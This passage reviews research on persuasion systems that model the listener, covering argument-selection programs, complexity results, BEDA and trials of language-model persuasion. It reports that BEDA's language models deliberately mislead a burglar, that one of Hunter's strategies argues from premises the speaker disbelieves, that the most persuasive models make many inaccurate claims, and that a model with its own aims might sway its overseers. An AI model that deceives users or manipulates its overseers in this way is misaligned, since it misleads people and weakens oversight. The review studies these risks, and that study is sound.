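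The concern score measures whether the program talked about what matters to people. Each argument has one or more concerns attached, such as student finances or the economy. At each turn after the first, the program pairs each concern in the arguments it used with each concern found only in the alternatives it passed over. It takes the share of people who prefer the passed-over concern in each pair, averages these shares and subtracts the result from 1. The concern score is the average of these results over all its turns.

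For example, suppose 75 per cent of people care more about student finances than about government finances, and the program has one reply on each subject. If the dialogue ends after either reply, the concern score is 0.75 for the reply on student finances and 0.25 for the one on government finances. Suppose also that the student finances reply would leave belief in the goal at 0.4 and the government finances reply would leave it at 0.9. The rewards are 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 and 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, so the program chooses the reply on student finances, even though it predicts that the user will end up disbelieving the goal.

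Hadoux and colleagues chose multiplication so that a low value for either number would lower the reward, and they note that other combinations are possible. Longer dialogues average the concern score over several turns, so such extreme cases should be less common. Still, if the aim is for the user to believe the goal, concerns should count only as far as they help achieve that. An argument's concerns could instead affect how much it changes the predicted belief, with that belief alone as the reward. The program did better than random choice in a study with participants, but that does not show that multiplication is the best way to combine the two numbers.

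### Why finding a winning move can be hard

Tree search does not guarantee finding the best move, and a result in complexity theory suggests that some compromise of this kind is unavoidable in large problems. In *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2013) studied a single turn of a dispute in which both sides share some facts and rules and each also has private rules. The speaker wants to know whether revealing some of their private rules would make their claim provable. A computer can quickly check any one selection of rules, but 30 private rules allow more than a billion selections.

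A speaker who always reveals everything can give the opponent new arguments. In the paper's courtroom example, an accused person says that someone had stolen the identity card found near the crime scene, and later claims to have been at a certain facility at the time. The prosecutor uses this alibi to argue that the card was not stolen, since nobody can enter the facility without one. But saying as little as possible can also fail, because a speaker can sometimes defend a claim only by ruling out the premise of a likely objection in advance.

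Governatori and his co-authors proved that the problem is NP-complete. This means that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and that a fast method for finding solutions would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. *Strategic Argumentation* (Governatori, Maher and Olivieri, 2021) outlines a simpler proof, which turns a standard hard puzzle into a dispute. The puzzle is to find truth values that satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition offers three alternatives, such as "x is true, y is false or z is true".

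In the corresponding dispute, the speaker has two private rules for each statement, one asserting it and one denying it, which cancel out if both are used. Under the public rules, each condition holds if any of its three alternatives does, and the speaker's claim follows if all the conditions hold. The speaker can win exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast way of finding a winning move would also solve the puzzle quickly.

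The theorem is about the worst case as problems grow, and it matters little for one turn of an ordinary conversation. Thirteen private rules allow only 8,192 selections, and a computer can check them all. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that usually find a good move, or fast methods for graphs with a convenient structure.

The problem in the theorem is also narrower than the one a persuader faces. It covers only whether a move would establish the claim for now, not whether the claim would survive the reply. Finding a strategy that wins against every reply is harder still. Governatori, Maher and Olivieri report that this problem is PSPACE-complete, like many two-player games, even for a player who has secretly learned all of the other side's arguments. They suggest that this difficulty could discourage players from spying on each other, though it would be little obstacle in a dispute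 with a dozen arguments.

The advisor at the start of this section has only two replies and one question to choose from, and can do the calculation by hand in a minute. The hard part is knowing whether 60 per cent is the right estimate, and complexity results don't help with that.

### Language models that speak from estimated beliefs

The methods so far choose from a list of prepared arguments. A language model can write its own, and a designer can use a belief model to tell it what to write about. *BEDA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, which starts with a given list of statements that may matter to the dialogue. A small trained model estimates, for each statement, whether it is true and whether the other party knows it. A large language model then receives a selected statement and writes the next message.

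The selection depends on the purpose of the message. Let E be a statement and ε a small number. In both cases the speaker must be nearly sure that E is true:

P(E) ≥ 1 − ε.

For what Li and colleagues call an alignment act, which builds on common ground, the speaker must also be nearly sure that the listener knows E. An adversarial act uses information that the listener lacks, so the speaker must be nearly sure that the listener does not know E.

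They tested the system on three tasks in which language models played both sides. In the keeper and burglar game, a keeper tries to mislead a burglar about which of two containers holds something valuable. In Mutual Friends, two agents with separate lists try to identify the one friend they share. In the third task, two campers negotiate over supplies. The table gives success rates for some of the models in the first two tasks:

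| Task | Language model | No belief estimates | Random estimates | BEDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper and burglar | GPT-4.1-nano | 52.7% | 59.3% | 73.3% |
| Keeper and burglar | Qwen2.5 (14B) | 80.2% | 80.9% | 92.7% |
| Keeper and burglar | LLaMA2 (13B) | 46.6% | 43.7% | 51.6% |
| Mutual Friends | GPT-3.5 | 10.7% | 14.3% | 41.1% |
| Mutual Friends | GPT-4 | 75.0% | 75.1% | 82.5% |
| Mutual Friends | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 33.3% | 15.9% | 31.9% |

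Across the seven models in the keeper and burglar game, the average gain was about 11 percentage points. Random estimates gave a gain of about 2 points, so most of the benefit came from estimating the burglar's knowledge correctly, not just from having a statement to talk about. The smallest gain, 5 points for LLaMA2 (13B), could be due to chance, since there were only 150 test settings, each run three times.

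In Mutual Friends, BEDA's average gain was 9.3 points across five models, but most of that came from GPT-3.5, and Qwen2.5 (7B) did slightly worse with BEDA than without it. An earlier system, MindDial, puts all the estimated beliefs into the prompt. With GPT-4 it reached 76 per cent, hardly better than random estimates, which suggests that choosing which beliefs to use matters as much as having them. In the negotiation, BEDA got the best deals on average, although its estimates were right only 74 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent in the other two tasks.

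BEDA uses a separate model to find out what the listener knows, which o3 did badly in MindGames. But Li and colleagues supplied the list of relevant statements, and in a real conversation, working out what belongs on that list would be part of the difficulty. Rachel's wheelchair, for instance, would not be on it. They also used language models that are now old, and stronger ones may need less help.

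### Arguments the speaker does not believe

An adversarial act in BEDA starts from a statement that the speaker believes, but in the keeper and burglar game it is meant to deceive. In one published dialogue, the keeper truthfully says that noises are coming from the container with the watch in it, to make the burglar suspicious of that container. The keeper also falsely calls the other container the safer choice. The rule applies only to the selected statement, so the language model is free to add others.

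Hunter, in *Modelling Uncertainty in Persuasion*, makes the speaker's own beliefs part of the choice. An argument is good for an agent if the agent's probability that all its premises are true reaches some threshold. The persuader has a probability distribution of their own and an estimate of the listener's. Hunter compares three strategies:

- **Exhaustive:** present the arguments that are good for the speaker.
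- **Shared:** present only those that are also good for the listener.
- **Listener only:** present any argument that is good for the listener, whether or not the speaker believes it.

Hunter's example is a husband who wants his wife to agree to buy a certain car. He could say that it is a nice red and that colour is all that matters, or that it is the most economical and the easiest to drive. Suppose there is also an argument about resale value, and that the threshold is 0.5:

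| Argument for the car | Husband's belief | His estimate of his wife's belief | Strategies that allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is red, and only colour matters | 0.9 | 0.1 | Exhaustive |
| It is economical and easy to drive | 0.8 | 0.8 | All three |
| It will keep its value | 0.2 | 0.9 | Listener only |

Hunter shows that the shared strategy leads to shorter dialogues on average than the exhaustive one, because the speaker skips arguments that the listener will reject. With the third strategy, the speaker can always win under some general conditions. If the wife did not care about running costs, the shared strategy would leave the husband with nothing to say, but he could still win by talking about resale value.

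The third strategy depends more on an accurate opponent model. If the husband misjudges his wife while using the shared strategy, he still makes an argument he believes. With the third, he could make one that neither of them believes, which happens if she also doubts that the car will keep its value. Winning also means only that the claim is acceptable at the end of the dialogue, so the calculation ignores what happens when the wife tries to sell the car.

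The tuition-fees program effectively follows the third strategy. Its reward doesn't depend on whether an argument is true, and it always takes the side the user opposes. At least 79 of its 146 arguments appear in both graphs, typically for the goal in one and against it in the other. The program has no opinion on fees, so it can't be insincere in the way the husband can. Its designers can still decide which arguments are accurate enough to include.

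A designer who wants an honest persuader could start by removing every argument that the speaker does not believe, which also makes the search smaller. But the speaker can still mislead people by leaving things out. The advisor who waits to mention that volunteers run the programme says nothing false, but a student who worries only about weight may join without learning who teaches the diet course. To prevent that, the designer would have to make the system disclose certain facts, even though it will then persuade fewer people.

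## Evidence on whether modelling the listener improves persuasion

Researchers can test whether a listener model helps by randomly assigning people to a persuader with or without one and comparing how much the two groups change their minds. Only a few trials have tested formal models of argumentation this way, while many more have tested language models given information about the listener.

Hadoux and colleagues review the early trials with participants. In 2016 Rosenfeld and Kraus studied a program that predicted which arguments a person would use and chose its own moves based on those predictions. In a 2019 trial with 100 people, Hadoux and Hunter tested a program that used listeners' concerns but not their beliefs. It answered each objection with the reply whose subject the listener cared about most, and it persuaded people better than random replies did. In 2020 Chalaguine and Hunter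 reported that using concerns also helped a chatbot persuade people. Participants typed their own arguments about university fees, and the chatbot matched these to a collection of more than 1,000 crowdsourced arguments.

### The student-fee trial

Hadoux and colleagues then tested their tuition-fees program, which combines beliefs with concerns. They recruited 261 British adults online and kept 245 after removing submissions with technical faults. Each participant used a slider from −3 to 3 to show how strongly they opposed or favoured abolishing the £9,000 fee. The slider did not accept 0, so everyone had to take a side, and the program argued for the other side. Afterwards, participants answered the same question again.

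The advanced system chose its arguments with a tree search that used the listener model. The baseline system had the same argument graphs but picked its counterarguments at random. In the table, a positive change means a move towards the side the program argued for.

| | Advanced system | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 126 | 119 |
| Average change | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| Moved the intended way | 51.6% | 48.7% |
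| Did not move | 7.1% | 14.3% |
| Moved the other way | 41.3% | 37.0% |
| p-value for change within the group | 0.018 | 0.836 |
| Dialogues where the menu lacked the user's objection | 15.1% | 18.5% |

Hadoux and colleagues write that 55.77 per cent of the advanced system's users moved in the intended direction, but that covers only the 104 dialogues in which the system answered every objection. Among all 126 users, the figure was 51.6 per cent.

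Hadoux and colleagues conclude that the advanced system is better at changing beliefs, because the change was statistically significant in its group and not in the other. This does not follow, since two groups can change by almost the same amount and still fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold. The relevant test compares the change in one group with the change in the other, but they compared the groups directly only on their opinions before the dialogue (p = 0.71). A rough calculation from the published percentages shows that the shares who moved the intended way differ by about 3 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −10 to +15. The average changes differ by 0.023 on a slider six points long. A trial would need several thousand people in each group to detect a true difference that small.

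The p-values have another problem. People who want to abolish the fees start on the positive side of the slider, so the program succeeds if their answers fall, whereas it succeeds with people who want to keep the fees if their answers rise. The published statistics make sense only if the test for the whole group used the raw slider values, so that successes in one direction cancelled successes in the other. This weakened the baseline's result more, because its 25 defenders of the fees moved by an average of 0.309 in the intended direction, compared with 0.224 for the 26 in the advanced group. Measuring each move relative to its intended direction and combining the subgroup results gives p-values of roughly 0.05 for the baseline and 0.002 for the advanced system. The advanced system still has the stronger result, but there is also some evidence that the baseline persuaded people.

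The best evidence for the advanced system comes from the people who wanted to abolish the fees, about four fifths of the sample. Those who used the advanced system moved by 0.146 (p = 0.004), and those who used the baseline moved by 0.094 (p = 0.165). The published analysis doesn't test the difference between these two groups either.

### Winning the argument without changing the listener's mind

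Under Dung's semantics, the program's goal is accepted if the program answers every objection. By that standard, the advanced system won 83 per cent of its dialogues and the baseline won 65 per cent. But in the dialogues they won, listeners moved by an average of only 0.165 with the advanced system and 0.203 with the baseline, or about 3 per cent of the slider's length. More than a third of the advanced system's listeners in these dialogues moved away from the goal. The first parent in the vaccine example, who gave up the only stated objection but still disagreed, therefore seems fairly typical.

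In dialogues where every objection was answered, the random baseline moved people slightly more than the advanced system did. The baseline's overall average was lower because it left more objections unanswered, and people moved by only 0.022 in those incomplete dialogues. The comparison is loose, since people who raise one easily answered objection may be easier to persuade anyway. Still, it suggests that the advanced system's small lead could come from planning ahead to cover the objections rather than from knowing which arguments a listener would find convincing.

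The trial also cannot separate the effect of modelling beliefs from that of modelling concerns, because the program's reward multiplies the two and no group met a version with only one of them. The program drew the beliefs from the same survey curves for everybody, and varied only the concerns with the participant's personality and background. To separate the two effects, researchers would need at least four versions of the program (beliefs only, concerns only, both and neither), all planning equally far ahead.

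In about one dialogue in six, the user rejected an argument for a reason that wasn't on the menu, as Rachel did with the yoga classes. A more accurate belief model would not have supplied these missing objections. Hadoux and colleagues accept that their graphs needed more arguments.

### Demographic facts

A language model can reply to objections that nobody anticipated, so it isn't limited to a menu of prewritten replies. Researchers have mostly asked whether it argues better when given a profile of the listener. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages that matched the reader's psychological profile. Across four studies with 1,788 people, these messages influenced readers more than unpersonalised ones.

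In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 900 Americans to debate a person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes on topics such as school uniforms. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

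The best-known result is that GPT-4 with the participant's profile had 81.2 per cent higher odds of increasing the participant's agreement than a human opponent without it. (The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen.) But that comparison changes both the opponent and the information. GPT-4 without the profile also had 21.9 per cent higher odds than people without it, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.30). People who received the profile did no better than people who didn't.

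Comparing GPT-4 with and without the profile isolates the profile's effect. Salvi and colleagues originally reported a significant difference (p = 0.04), but in September 2026 they corrected a calculation error in *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026). In the corrected analysis, the profile raised the odds by 48.7 per cent, with a confidence interval from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent and p = 0.07. The interval includes both no effect and a very large one. They now write that this comparison cannot conclusively establish an advantage.

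The debate format may also have limited what GPT-4 could do with the profile. Participants had to defend a randomly assigned side, so GPT-4 could not rely on their arguments as evidence of what they believed.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports that personalisation appeared to be the most effective strategy when Lin and colleagues looked back over their conversations, but that it was ineffective in a later experiment with a control group that received no personalised answers. A persuader may personalise more with listeners who are already cooperative, which would make the strategy look more effective than it is.

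### Prior opinions and stated reasons

A person's age and education are weak evidence of which argument they believe, and their explanation of their opinion should be much more useful. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) included such explanations in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Language models tried to move each participant towards a position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale.

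They tested three ways of personalising the conversation:

- They added the participant's initial rating and written explanation to the model's instructions.
- They trained the model on conversations that came with these details and nine demographic and political facts about the participant.
- They used a second model, trained on the same information, to pick the most promising of several draft replies.

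On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No personalisation method added more than 1 point in any experiment. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than a basic instruction to be persuasive. Across instructions, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, so the gain from knowing the listener's opinion and reasons was about the same as the gain associated with one or two more claims.

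This is good evidence that a profile supplied in advance adds little, but weaker evidence about listener models in general. The model without a profile could still learn the listener's objections from the replies during a conversation, usually of about seven turns. The experiment therefore measured what the profile adds at the start. A persuader that ignored the listener's replies might do much worse, but the experiment did not test one.

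The experiments also don't separate the effects of prior opinion and stated reasons, since the model always received both together. Methods that added demographic facts had similarly small effects, so there is no sign that those facts mattered much.

The amount of information also seems to explain why language models can beat skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, who had prepared for hours and could earn cash prizes. The models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters. In a later experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after coaching that included seeing how far each of their earlier listeners had moved and what the model would have said instead. They still trailed by 4.1 points. But when the researchers restricted a model to replies of about 50 words at human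 typing speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. If the models' advantage came mainly from understanding the listener better, some of it would probably remain in shorter replies.

### When leaving something out matters

In the MindGames experiments, Moore and colleagues also used human listeners, who either played an assigned role or had their own preferences. Seeing what the listener knew and wanted had helped o3 greatly with the simulated listener, but the results with people were less clear:

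| Persuader and listener | Success without the information | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| o3, listener playing a role | 51% | 66% |
| People, listener playing a role | 34% | 35% |
| o3, listener with their own preferences | 43% | 94% |
| People, listener with their own preferences | 37% | 54% |

The increase from 43 to 94 per cent is the largest benefit from a listener model in any of these trials with people, but it is based on 23 games without the information and 18 with it. It is statistically significant under the planned rules for excluding games, but not under looser ones. None of the other three differences is significant.

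If the effect is real, the game's design may explain why it is so much larger than the 0.43 points on a political issue. In MindGames, revealing every fact favours a rival proposal, whereas in an ordinary political conversation one more supporting fact rarely does much harm, and a persuader can do well by listing them all. A listener model should therefore help most where a badly chosen argument can backfire, as when the advisor told a student worried about weight that volunteers ran the programme.

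An inaccurate profile can also be worse than none. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), which tested appeals for charitable donations, reports that messages language models had personalised for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. Correctly personalised messages did better than generic ones in one of two studies. A small average benefit from personalisation could therefore combine gains from accurate profiles with losses from inaccurate ones. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, argues that researchers should ask which kind of personalisation helps and by how much, instead of whether it helps at all.

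### Answering a person's own reasons

The largest changes in belief come from conversations about conspiracy theories. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported two experiments in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A language model then argued against the theory, addressing the evidence they had given. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other, which is unusually large for a correction.

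In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) looked for the cause by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Across two experiments, 2,193 American adults rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Most began above 80.

| Experiment | Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| 1 | Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
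| 1 | Model's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| 1 | Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | Participants told the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| 1 | Model told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| 2 | Standard dialogue | 14.6 |
| 2 | One tailored message, no dialogue | 11.8 |
| 2 | Dialogue on an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, only removing facts and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. The other versions may have differed from each other by less than about 6 points, which was too small a difference for the experiment to detect reliably.

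The experiments do not show how much modelling the listener contributed, because every version of the persuader had access to each person's own reasons. The version without facts shows that knowing someone's reasons achieves little if the persuader has no evidence to offer. Researchers could test the effect of facts without those reasons by showing participants a factual reply that the model had written for someone else who believed the same theory. If that reply worked equally well, knowing each person's reasons would be unnecessary.

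Some indirect evidence suggests that knowing the listener's reasons helps. In the political experiments, a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message. In the conspiracy experiments, where the single message already took the person's reasons into account, the dialogue was only about 27 per cent more persuasive. One possible explanation is that a conversation works partly by revealing the listener's reasons, and adds less when the persuader has them from the start. However, the topics and message lengths also differed, and the conspiracy result is uncertain. The single message kept an estimated 79 per cent of the dialogue's effect, with an interval of 58 to 101 per cent.

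Stated reasons may also matter more for conspiracy theories than for political issues. People who oppose a tax tend to give a few familiar reasons, and a general case against their position will probably cover most of them. But someone who believes in a conspiracy may rely on a particular photograph or document that a general reply would not mention. Costello and colleagues suggest that the models do well because they can draw on information about nearly all such evidence, which no human could do.

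In the second experiment, the effect did not vary detectably with how strongly people believed the theory at the start. The effect was 9.8 points among people who called the theory very important to their worldview and 14.7 among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. These results do not support the idea that strong beliefs hardly respond to argument, but most participants remained believers. Of those who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23 per cent ended below it after the standard dialogue, compared with 1.5 per cent after the unrelated one.

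### Manipulation and correction

A persuader that knows why someone holds a belief can use this to mislead them. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) warn that persuasive language models could help people spread disinformation, run scams, or target individuals with coercive, personalised campaigns. A model with its own aims might also influence the people meant to check its behaviour. They cite work showing that language models can lead people to adopt conspiracy beliefs as well as give them up. Models can also affect behaviour. In another of their experiments, a model raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did.

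Knowledge of a listener can also make accurate correction possible, and honesty need not make persuasion much less effective. In the conspiracy experiments, belief fell by 9.1 points when participants knew in advance that the model would try to change their minds, not detectably less than the 10.9 points in the standard dialogue. A model that only tried to inform people did as well as one that tried to persuade them. But a correction may not protect people from the next false claim. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) concludes that such conversations leave people with no lasting skill at telling true claims from false ones.

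Inaccuracy is a more serious problem for this reply than secrecy. In the political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When they told one version of GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate.

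The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. A designer can therefore expect to lose little influence by removing false claims. But the fabrications also did not make the model significantly less persuasive, so listeners apparently did not notice them or did not mind.

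These results also suggest that withholding personal data from language models would be a weak safeguard. In the political experiments, it would have reduced the average effect by less than half a point, and people reveal their reasons during a conversation anyway. Checking the models' claims would address more of the harm. These conclusions may not hold for every kind of manipulation because, as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes, most of the research concerns public policy and uses participants from Britain and the United States. A fraudster who knows that someone is lonely or in debt might gain much more from that knowledge than a campaigner does from knowing a voter's opinion of a tax.
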